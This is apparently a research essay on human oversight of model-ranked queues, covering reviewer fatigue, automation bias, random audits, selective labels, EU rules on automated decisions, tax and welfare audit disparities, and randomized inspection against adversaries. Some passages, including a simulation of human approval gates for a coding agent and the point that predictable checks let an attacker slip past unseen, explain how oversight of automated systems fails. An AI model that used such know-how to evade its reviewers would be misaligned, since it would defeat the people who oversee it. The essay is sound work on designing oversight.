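Compared with using the AI alone, results were better when people judged only the statements the AI had low confidence in, but slightly worse when people had the final word on every statement. The second result weighs against reserving every verdict for a person.

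As models improve, having people decide every case becomes harder to justify on accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly when it could search the web. The researchers predict that people who saw its estimates and decided every case would classify only 83.0% correctly. The best division of work between people and the model would give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the older model's in 2024.

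The task favors automation in some ways. The participants were amateurs, wrongly judging a statement true counted no more heavily than wrongly judging one false, and nobody was writing statements to fool the AI. An attacker who can influence a model's score may be able to make the model confidently wrong, and this experiment didn't test how well people would cope with that.

### When real problems are rare

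People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a model's advice. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a typical experiment, people look for a letter T among many Ls and say whether it is there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of the images. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners, though those figures also reflect the difficulty of the work.

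People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, favors the last explanation.

If alert triage works similarly, a good ranking should help, because it makes attacks less rare in the analyst's queue. Attacks are 0.2% of the company's 10,000 alerts but 3.2% of the 500 that the model selects. That is still well below the 10% at which searchers in the laboratory already miss many targets. If the analysts dismissed 40% of the attacks they opened, they would catch about 10 of the day's 20 attacks instead of 16. Reading an alert is not the same as searching a picture, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

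The effect should be worst among the alerts the model scores low. Only 4 of those 9,500 are attacks, or one in 2,375. An analyst checking them for the model's mistakes could work for days without finding one, and may be paying little attention when one appears.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable, according to a summary of their work in Knowledge at Wharton. Suppose a reviewer needs $1 per item to make careful reading worth the effort. If the reviewer is instead paid a bonus for each mistake found, the bonus has to be at least $100 when one item in 100 is wrong, and at least $10,000 when one in 10,000 is wrong. Bastani and Cachon say some organizations may therefore rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers engaged.

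### More alerts for each reviewer

People also get tired. Each extra alert an analyst reads leaves less attention for the others, though a company worried about missed attacks may want analysts to read as many as possible. Two recent papers argue that sending everything to people can make a system less safe. Both results come from simulations and depend heavily on the assumptions.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated three detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks. In the simulation, an analyst who reviews an alert recognizes a real attack 90% of the time and mistakes a false alarm for an attack 5% of the time. When analysts reviewed 12% of the alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, those figures fell to 88.5% and 0.7%.

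This analyst never tires. Detection falls because the simulation treats every alert that nobody reviews as a caught attack. If p is the share of alerts that analysts review, then:

detection = 0.984 × (0.9p + 1 − p)

An unreviewed attack alert therefore always counts as a success, while a reviewed one has a 10% chance of being wrongly dismissed. This could fit a system that automatically blocks whatever it flags and where analysts can only lift the block. But most of the queues discussed so far treat an unopened alert as harmless. For those queues, the "+ 1 − p" term disappears, and reviewing 12% of the alerts at random would detect only about 11% of attacks. Full review would still detect 88.5%, so it would now be by far the better choice.

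The fall in detection may be worth accepting even for a system that blocks automatically. Among 10,000 events with 200 attacks, full review would miss 17 more attacks but prevent about 1,170 wrong blocks. Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas don't support their suggestion that a middle amount of review is best, because detection and false alarms both change linearly with the amount of review. If each missed attack, false alarm and review carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to review either everything or nothing, unless the two are exactly tied.

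Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, does simulate fatigue. The setting is a coding agent whose riskier actions, such as deleting files, need a person's approval. The test set contains 125 deliberately difficult actions. A language model scores their risk, and the system escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is:

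reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 actions. The share stopped then falls by two percentage points with each further action, until it levels off at one in five from the 65th action on.

| Actions the reviewer can handle before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
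|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets through dangerous ones that the model scored low, and escalating too many wears out the reviewer, so the safest rate is in the middle. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed curve, and proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the curve. Few people would doubt that reviewers tire, but full escalation could be the safest choice if they tired more slowly or took a short break.

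The table also suggests that adding capacity helps more than adjusting the threshold. For a reviewer who can handle 25 actions, moving from full escalation to the best rate cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity to 50 cuts that share to 39% even with full escalation, and to 22% at the best rate. Two reviewers who split the work might do as well as one with twice the capacity.

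### Protecting independent judgment

The most direct way to keep a model's opinion from influencing a verdict is to hide it. In Bono's trial, analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from leaving out the emails that the agent judged harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. A team could therefore hide those and keep most of the benefit. The most useful figure would be how often the blind group missed the email with the reversed verdict, but Bono doesn't report that group's accuracy by type of email.

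When people had to decide every case in the fact-checking experiment, hiding the model's estimates lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%. But when the model handled the cases it was confident about, hiding its estimates on the others made almost no difference, because an estimate close to 50% gives a person very little information.

A hidden score can still influence people through the order of the queue. An analyst who has found several attacks near the top and none for the last hour will probably guess that the remaining alerts are harmless. A team could shuffle each day's selected alerts before analysts see them, provided none is so urgent that it must come first.

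Another approach is to show people the model's opinion only after they have recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but people can still change a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave a diagnosis before they saw any AI feedback. After the feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong.

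Having people do more research may not help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They were more confident in GPT-4's answer after checking it than before, even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was about 74%, and GPT-4's was 75%.

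Many participants took finding no contrary evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was right. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested on security alerts made a similar mistake when their searches found nothing. A half-hour investigation may look in the records like a careful independent check, but it adds little if the investigator only looked for reasons to agree.

The first judgment is more useful if the team keeps it. An analyst could record a verdict, see the model's, and send the alert to a colleague whenever the two differ. The model's verdict could then trigger another review without causing the analyst to drop a correct suspicion. This takes more time, and it works only if the analyst makes a real effort before seeing the model's verdict.

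Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations meant to help people catch a model's mistakes can increase over-reliance on the model. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the model's output is much easier than doing the task alone. For example, an analyst can quickly check a link to the log entry that raised an alarm, while a fluent paragraph about why an email seems legitimate mainly makes the verdict more persuasive.

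Teams can also plant known cases in the queue. Many countries require this at airports, where software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Airports mainly use it to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

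In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T in 250 images, of which 10% contained one. Adding 50 images with known targets, followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets that the students found without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment, 32 students searched for either a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes, and planted targets raised the share they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at items that resembled the targets planted most often, but they didn't look at more items.

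That explains the method's main weakness. When the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. A security team that plants familiar phishing emails may therefore get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting a new kind of attack. The method also takes time. If one item in six were planted, as in the first experiment, the analysts with 500 inspections a day would have about 417 left for real alerts.

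Planted cases are still useful for measuring how often analysts miss a known attack, which the ordinary record of closed alerts can't show. If the team falsely labels some of these cases "harmless", it can also measure how often analysts defer to a wrong label, as Bono did. Comparing results from the beginning and end of a shift would show how fatigue affects the team's own analysts, which would be a better basis for limiting workloads than an assumed fatigue curve.

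### When a score counts as a decision in law

European law sometimes treats a score as a decision even if a person makes the final choice. The leading case is SCHUFA (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan asked the agency for details about her score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

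The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court ruled that producing the score is such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

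The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Under the ruling, the agency needs a legal ground under Article 22, such as the applicant's explicit consent or a law that authorizes the practice.

The ruling concerns credit scores, so it doesn't settle the status of every ranked queue. Article 22 has little bearing on a software test or a network scan that doesn't affect anyone in particular. But if a bank buys fraud scores from another company and its staff close nearly every account with a high score, the score may itself count as a decision, even though a staff member clicks the button.

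The AI Act regulates the system itself, and its list of high-risk uses also includes credit scoring. The exemption for preparatory work comes from Article 6(3), which covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

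The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health, behavior or reliability. A program that sorts benefit claims by the type of form could qualify, but one that scores claimants by their likelihood of fraud could not, even if it only orders the files and an official reads every one. Among the listed uses, most of the ranking models that people are likely to worry about therefore cannot be exempt.

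The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. The exemption and its profiling exception appear to remain, since Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists neither among the key changes. The amendments changed the registration rules, which originally required providers who relied on the exemption to register their systems in an EU database, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR, on which the SCHUFA ruling is based, was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

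Neither "draws strongly" nor "materially influencing" has a numerical threshold. Frequent agreement between officials and a model is weak evidence of influence on its own, because both may be responding to the same facts. Reversing the model's label on a few test files would be more informative. If officials still reach the same verdicts, the model has little influence on them. In Bono's trial, the miss rate for malicious emails was 29 percentage points higher among analysts who saw a false "harmless" label. An authority with a similar result would struggle to argue that its model only prepares the files.

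## Items that nobody inspects: random checks, missed problems and unequal scrutiny

Reversing a model's label on a few test cases shows how much analysts rely on the label for the alerts they read, but it gives no information about the 9,500 alerts they never open. The team has a score for each of those alerts but no verdict, so it can't tell a correct low score from a missed attack.

The *selective labels* problem arises when people learn the truth only about cases that an earlier decision picked out. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*. If doctors order a definitive heart test only for patients whose first test looks worrying, hospital records will show few patients whom the first test wrongly cleared. The first test will then seem to miss fewer sick patients than it does.

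The company's records would be misleading in the same way. Analysts find 16 attacks, all in the top 500, so the log shows that the model caught every known attack, but its real recall is 80%. If the model got worse and caught only 12, the log would show 12 out of 12, and the team might think there had been fewer attacks that day.

### How a blind spot survives retraining

Retraining the model on the analysts' verdicts can make such a gap permanent. For example, the four missed attacks might be logins with stolen passwords, which the model scores low because they look like ordinary logins.

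1. The analysts open the 500 alerts with the highest scores. None of them is a stolen-password login.
2. The team adds the 500 verdicts to the training data. These include 16 attacks, but no example of a stolen password.
3. The team retrains the model, which now has more evidence about the attacks it already recognized and none about the others.
4. The next day the model again scores stolen-password logins low, and the analysts again open none of them.

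It is even worse if the team counts unopened alerts as harmless, because every missed attack then becomes a training example of harmless behavior.

Statisticians can often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail for selective labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. With a strict cutoff at place 500, for example, no alert below the cutoff has a verdict, so there is nothing to give extra weight to.

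If analysts sometimes open a low-scoring alert on their own initiative, this helps only a little. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with people who choose cases using information missing from the data. For example, an analyst may open an alert because a colleague phoned about it, and that alert is probably more suspicious than others with the same score.

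### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one police officer covers two areas, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, colored by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer sees a crime there, they add another ball of that color to the urn.

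If both areas have the same crime rate, nobody can ever tell from the records. In an urn model that starts with 609 balls for one area and 379 for the other, about 62% of patrols keep going to the first area, because that was its share of the old records. If the rates differ even slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols eventually go to B, even though it has only 52% of the crime.

Reaching that point can take a very long time, though. If both areas start with 100 recorded crimes and no records expire, B would still get only about 70% of the patrols by the time it had a million recorded crimes. The loop runs much faster when old data drop out, as they do in many real systems. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug-crime records from Oakland, removing about 1% of the records each day. Based on estimated drug use, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols.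 Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to nearly 100%.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is close to correct. That assumes residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and considerable evidence suggests they don't. The loop also seemed to persist in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, even when many crimes were reported. For a security team, the equivalent of a resident's report would be a customer or the police telling the company about a breach. Such reports are rare, but they are especially useful for training because they don't depend on the ranking.

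The urn is much simpler than a real ranking model, which can apply what it learns from one alert to similar ones. But the officer's lottery is less strict than a fixed cutoff, because an area with few balls still gets an occasional patrol, whereas an alert ranked 5,000th is never opened.

Ensign and colleagues correct for unequal policing by giving a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the area. Suppose police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and see one crime on a tenth of the days in each. They will record nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there gives 10 for both areas (9/0.9 and 1/0.1), which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

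### Estimating what the ranking missed

The same weighting works for alerts, tax returns and anything else that somebody can inspect at random. Each item i needs a known probability of inspection, πi, that is greater than zero. Let yi be 1 if the inspection finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

estimated number of problems = sum of yi/πi over all inspected items

Survey statisticians call this the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. It is right on average because an item with a one-in-95 chance of inspection counts as 95 items when it is inspected, which offsets the 94 times in 95 that it isn't.

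Suppose the analysts open the top 500 alerts as usual, plus 100 *random checks* from the other 9,500. The top 500 are certain to be opened, so each attack there counts once. Each of the other alerts has a 1 in 95 chance of being opened, so an attack found by a random check counts as 95. If the top 500 contain 16 attacks and the model has missed four others, the random checks will find none of those four on about 23 days out of 24, and the estimated total will be 16. On the other day it will be 111. The average is the correct 20, but a single day's estimate is unreliable.

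Even when a day's random checks find no attacks, they set an upper limit on the share of leftover alerts that are attacks. If that share is p, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 100 checks without a hit the team can be 95% confident that p is below 3%. With 9,500 leftover alerts, that limit still allows for up to 285 missed attacks.

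| Random checks among the 9,500 alerts | Extra analysts needed, at 50 alerts each | Missed attacks still possible if the checks find none | Chance of finding at least one attack if the model missed four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | about 285 | 4% |
| 300 | 6 | about 95 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 28 | 36% |
| 2,850 | 57 | about 10 | 76% |

Showing that the model missed fewer than 10 attacks therefore takes about 2,850 checks, more than five times the team's normal budget. (The 3/n rule slightly overstates the work when the sample is a large part of the pile. The exact figure is about 2,460.)

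Random checks are much better at exposing common problems than rare ones. If 5% of the uninspected items were faulty, as might happen with benefit claims or computer-written reports, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one faulty item. Attacks are too rare to find reliably this way. Even if the model put all 20 attacks in the leftover pile, 100 random checks would find one on only about one day in five. The team would notice sooner that the top 500 no longer contained any attacks.

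Results also add up over time, as long as the model and the attacks stay roughly the same. After 30 days, the team would have made 3,000 random checks. If none of them found an attack, the team could be 95% confident that the model missed fewer than 10 a day on average. If the model was missing four a day, the team would have a 72% chance of finding at least one by then.

The probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose 950 of the leftover alerts come from servers that hold customer data. The team could spread 50 checks across those alerts and 50 across the other 8,550. A hit would then count as 19 in the first group and 171 in the second. The estimate becomes steadier if most missed attacks are on the customer-data servers, and less steady if most are elsewhere.

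The formula counts only the attacks that analysts recognize. To correct for those they miss, the team could plant attacks among the random checks. If analysts recognized 60% of the planted attacks, the team could divide its estimate for the leftover alerts by 0.6, though real attacks may be harder to spot.

A team with no extra staff has to take the 100 random checks out of its ranked list, so it misses the attacks in places 401 to 500. That is a real loss in exchange for an estimate that is so imprecise on any one day. I still expect most teams to benefit from some random checks, because hardly anything else provides verdicts on items the model ranks too low to be inspected. Random checks also prevent attackers from relying on a low score to avoid inspection. Systems that check AI output as it arrives need them for similar reasons.

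### Letting a model choose the sample

A model can make random checks more efficient without making their result depend on whether the model is right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this when the goal is to estimate an average, such as the share of voters who approve of a politician. A model predicts each person's answer from details such as age and party. The pollsters then interview people at random, but with a higher probability where the model is less certain. The estimate is the average, over everyone, of:

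f + (y − f) × ξ/π

Here f is the model's prediction, y is the person's real answer, π is the probability of an interview, and ξ is 1 if the interview takes place and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model predicts that a voter approves (f = 1), but the voter actually disapproves (y = 0), and the chance of an interview is 25%. Without an interview, the voter contributes 1 to the average. With one, the voter contributes 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The expected contribution is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, which equals y. The model's mistakes cancel out on average, however bad the model is, because the pollsters know the interview probabilities.

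A bad model makes the estimate less precise. Each item adds (y − f)²(1/π − 1) to the variance, where y is the true value, f is the model's prediction and π is the item's chance of being checked. The variance therefore grows most from mistakes on items that the model was confident about and the pollsters rarely check. Zrnic and Candès limit this by mixing the model's probabilities with equal ones. If a security team mixed them half and half for its 100 random checks, even the alert that the model rated safest would have at least a 1-in-190 chance of inspection, and a real threat found there would count as up to 190 in the estimate.

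They tested the method on a survey about the candidates' messaging after the 2020 US presidential election. It needed over 85% fewer interviews for estimates about Joe Biden, and over 70% fewer for Donald Trump, than a random sample of the same precision that didn't use a model. Most of that reduction came from using the model's predictions at all, since the method needed only about 25% fewer interviews than a random sample that used the same predictions. On census data about age and income, the reduction relative to a random sample with the same predictions was over 60%. When the model had learned from only ten people, using it to guide the interviews could do worse than choosing people with equal probabilities.

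The method sends people to the cases the model is unsure about instead of the most suspicious ones, so it doesn't replace a ranked queue. It also suits common outcomes better than rare attacks, because its usual margin of error relies on a large sample. If the model predicts "benign" for all 9,500 leftover alerts and 100 checks find no attacks, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero. In that case, the 3/n rule, which allows for up to 285 missed attacks, is a much better guide.

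### Election audits

Election officials can get a strong guarantee from a few hundred checks. In many elections, voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people then read randomly chosen ballots by hand. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines it as an audit with a large, predetermined minimum chance of leading to a full hand count whenever that count would show a different outcome from the scanner's. With a *risk limit* of 5%, a wrong outcome has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected.

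The most efficient version compares the scanner's record of each chosen ballot with a person's reading of it. Suppose the scanner reports that one candidate beat another by 2% of the ballots. Changing a vote from the loser to the winner shifts the margin by two votes, so if the reported winner really lost, the scanner must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. The chance that 300 random ballots include no misread ones is then at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 match, the officials can stop. Otherwise they read more ballots, and may have to count all of them by hand.

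Officials can also check whether the winner leads in a random sample of ballots without using the machine's individual records, but this takes many more ballots. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), the number of ballots grows with 1/μ for a comparison and with 1/μ² without one, where μ is the margin. At a margin of 2%, the check without a comparison needs roughly 50 times as many ballots. The machine's records therefore save much work, but whether its result stands depends on the ballots read by hand.

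The guarantee depends on how auditors read the paper and on whether the paper is genuine and complete. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends that auditors record what they see before comparing it with the machine's reading, which presumably makes that reading less likely to influence them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes separate *compliance audits* of matters such as physical security and who has handled the ballots. Security teams also depend on complete records, because an intruder who deletes log entries can mislead even a careful analyst.

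Election audits need so few checks because a small number of errors can't change the outcome. In the example, errors on nearly 1% of the ballots wouldn't change the result. Among the leftover security alerts, the same 300 clean checks could still leave up to about 95 attacks undetected, and a single missed attack can be a disaster.

### Tax audits

Tax authorities combine risk scores, human verdicts and random checks on a national scale. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audited about 780,000 of 148 million individual returns for 2014, or one in 190. The IRS chooses most of the returns it audits using simple rules, staff judgment and risk scores. Examiners then decide whether the taxpayer owes more, and the taxpayer can appeal. About 2% of the audits belong to the National Research Program, in which the IRS draws a random sample from different groups of taxpayers and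 checks each sampled return almost line by line.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly 72,000 random audits to work out what the IRS would have found if it had chosen returns in other ways. Ordinary audits alone would not have been enough, because they give no verdicts on the returns that the IRS didn't audit.

"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't collect data on race. The estimate is a range because the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low and moderate incomes. Among those claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate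 of others.

When the researchers divided claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants faced more audits in every group, so differences in unpaid tax don't explain the disparity. Much of it came from what the IRS had chosen to look for. Its main program for these claimants targeted wrongly claimed credits, such as a credit for a child who lived elsewhere. The people who underreported the most tax were disproportionately not Black. They often had business income, and hid so much of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. Looking only at their credits counts just part of what they owe.

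In the researchers' simulations, choosing returns by total underreported tax would have meant auditing Black claimants at a lower rate than others. It would also have found more unpaid tax, although each audit would have cost more. The disparity in audit rates would exist even if examiners decided every case correctly.

Selecting someone for an audit can also nearly decide the outcome. About 70% of audits take place by mail, and the IRS generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Someone who moved house or didn't understand the letter can lose a credit they were entitled to, even though no examiner weighed any evidence. If the agency trained a model on such results, the model would partly learn to predict who fails to answer letters.

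The IRS has accepted the general findings and made several changes. In a letter to Congress, then-commissioner Werfel (2023) announced a large cut in mail audits of certain credits and a change in how risk scores treat information about where children live. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS also now adjusts its selection during the season instead of taking a fixed number of returns, because people who claim the EITC early in the season differ from those who file late.

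TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector for tax administration, confirms that EITC audits fell significantly and that the IRS introduced a new scoring model. The IRS also planned trials of two machine-learning models. One would be tested against the existing rules for finding wrongly claimed credits, and the other is designed to find overstated business expenses, as the study's results would suggest. The IRS also filled in many missing Social Security numbers for parents, which it uses to check claims for children, but records are still less complete for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

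It isn't clear how much of the disparity these changes have removed. Doing fewer EITC audits spares some claimants but doesn't by itself change how the IRS chooses among them. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had no results yet and no measurable goals for reducing the disparity, though the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on those two groups. The IRS also has less capacity to inspect returns. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. An agency short of staff may be tempted to cut random audits first, since they target no one in particular, but it would then lose its best measure of what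 the risk scores miss.

### When being selected is the burden

Unlike opening an alert, investigating a person can be hard on them even when it ends well. The IRS typically freezes the refunds of its poorest taxpayers while it audits their returns. Amsterdam faced a similar problem when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. According to the City of Amsterdam, an employee checked the applications that the model labeled. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, though a flag didn't mean rejection.

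The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It used an easily explained type of model with 15 inputs, which did not include gender or ethnic background. But it trained the model on past investigations, a clear case of selective labels. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

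In a first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch people differently. Which group it treated worse depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants without a problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
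| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch were far more likely to face an investigation. Someone who looked only at the last row might conclude that the model was harder on Dutch people, because flags on them were less likely to be justified. The city chose to equalize the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is sensible if the investigation itself does harm. A fair verdict isn't enough, since at least a third of the flagged people in each group would have gone through an investigation for nothing.

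The city changed the weights of its training cases, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. It then used the model on all new applications for a few months in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the share that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city shelved the project.

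Some of this was probably avoidable. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, as Lighthouse Reports points out. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The model had completely replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had left a random tenth of applications with the old process, it could have seen whether the model or the applicants had changed.

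Britain's welfare department is testing a model that chooses which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In October 2026 a member of parliament had asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were justified, and how the rates differed between groups. The department replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures for any group, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). If the department also reviewed some claims at random during its trial, it could find out whom the model selects needlessly and which errors it misses.

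## Adversaries who exploit the ranking

An attacker can adapt to a new ranking model, whereas honest mistakes on benefit claims stay the same when a welfare department adopts one. An intruder who learns which alerts a security team inspects can choose an attack that triggers alerts the team usually doesn't open, or fill the queue so that the team runs out of time.

### A game with one inspection

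Suppose an intruder makes one of two attacks each day. The first costs the company $3 million and the second $1 million. Each raises its own type of alert, and the analysts have time to inspect only one type a day. They never make mistakes, so they stop any attack whose alert they inspect.

The obvious ranking puts the more damaging attack first. Once the intruder notices, they switch to the second attack, and the company loses 1 a day. Always inspecting for the second attack is worse, because the intruder then uses the first and the company loses 3 a day.

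The analysts can do better by choosing at random. If they inspect the first type with probability p, the expected losses are:

first attack: 3 × (1 − p)

second attack: 1 × p

The intruder will use whichever attack does more damage. Raising p reduces the damage from the first attack and increases the damage from the second, so the worst-case damage is smallest when the two are equal. That gives 3(1 − p) = p, or p = 3/4, and the company loses 0.75 a day on average whichever attack the intruder uses.

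| What the analysts inspect | Loss from the first attack | Loss from the second attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first type | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the second type | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Either type, by coin flip | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The first type with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The intruder gains nothing by knowing that p is 3/4, as long as they can't predict the day's draw. The odds still matter, because a coin flip is also unpredictable but does worse in the worst case than the fixed ranking.

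In this game, a predictable order of checks fails even though analysts never give a wrong verdict, because the intruder can pick an attack that never reaches an analyst.

The analysts can also draw the wrong conclusion from their records. An intruder who expects the analysts to adapt will use the first attack on only a quarter of days, since that makes both types equally worth inspecting. The analysts then catch each attack on 3 days in 16, so the two look equally common in their records, although the second is three times as frequent. Dividing each count by the probability of inspection, as with random checks, gives the correct frequencies.

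### Auditing hospital records

Mathematicians have studied inspection games since at least the 1960s, when they used them to plan checks on compliance with arms-control treaties. In later models called *Stackelberg security games*, the defender commits to a randomized plan, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) list airport security, coast guard patrols and poaching prevention among the uses of these games in *Get Your Workload in Order*, and adapt the idea to alerts about database misuse.

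The main example is Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. Hospitals give employees broad access because they can't predict who will need which record, so an employee can also look up a neighbor or a relative. The study used seven types of alert for such cases, for instance when the employee and the patient share a last name or an address. Together they produced about 420 alerts on an average day.

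The auditor caps the number of inspections for each alert type, then draws an order of types at random, with probabilities computed in advance. The auditor inspects alerts of the first type until reaching the cap or running out of alerts, then moves to the next type, until the day's budget is gone. The caps prevent one type with many alerts from using the whole budget. Finding the exact best caps is hard, but the randomization can be simple. In a small test with four alert types, the best policy always used just four of the 24 possible orders.

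Inspecting alerts in a fixed order, starting with the most damaging type of misuse, did very poorly because simulated employees could predict the order and choose another type. With the computed policy, about 90 inspections a day were enough to deter every simulated employee, even though that covers less than a quarter of the alerts.

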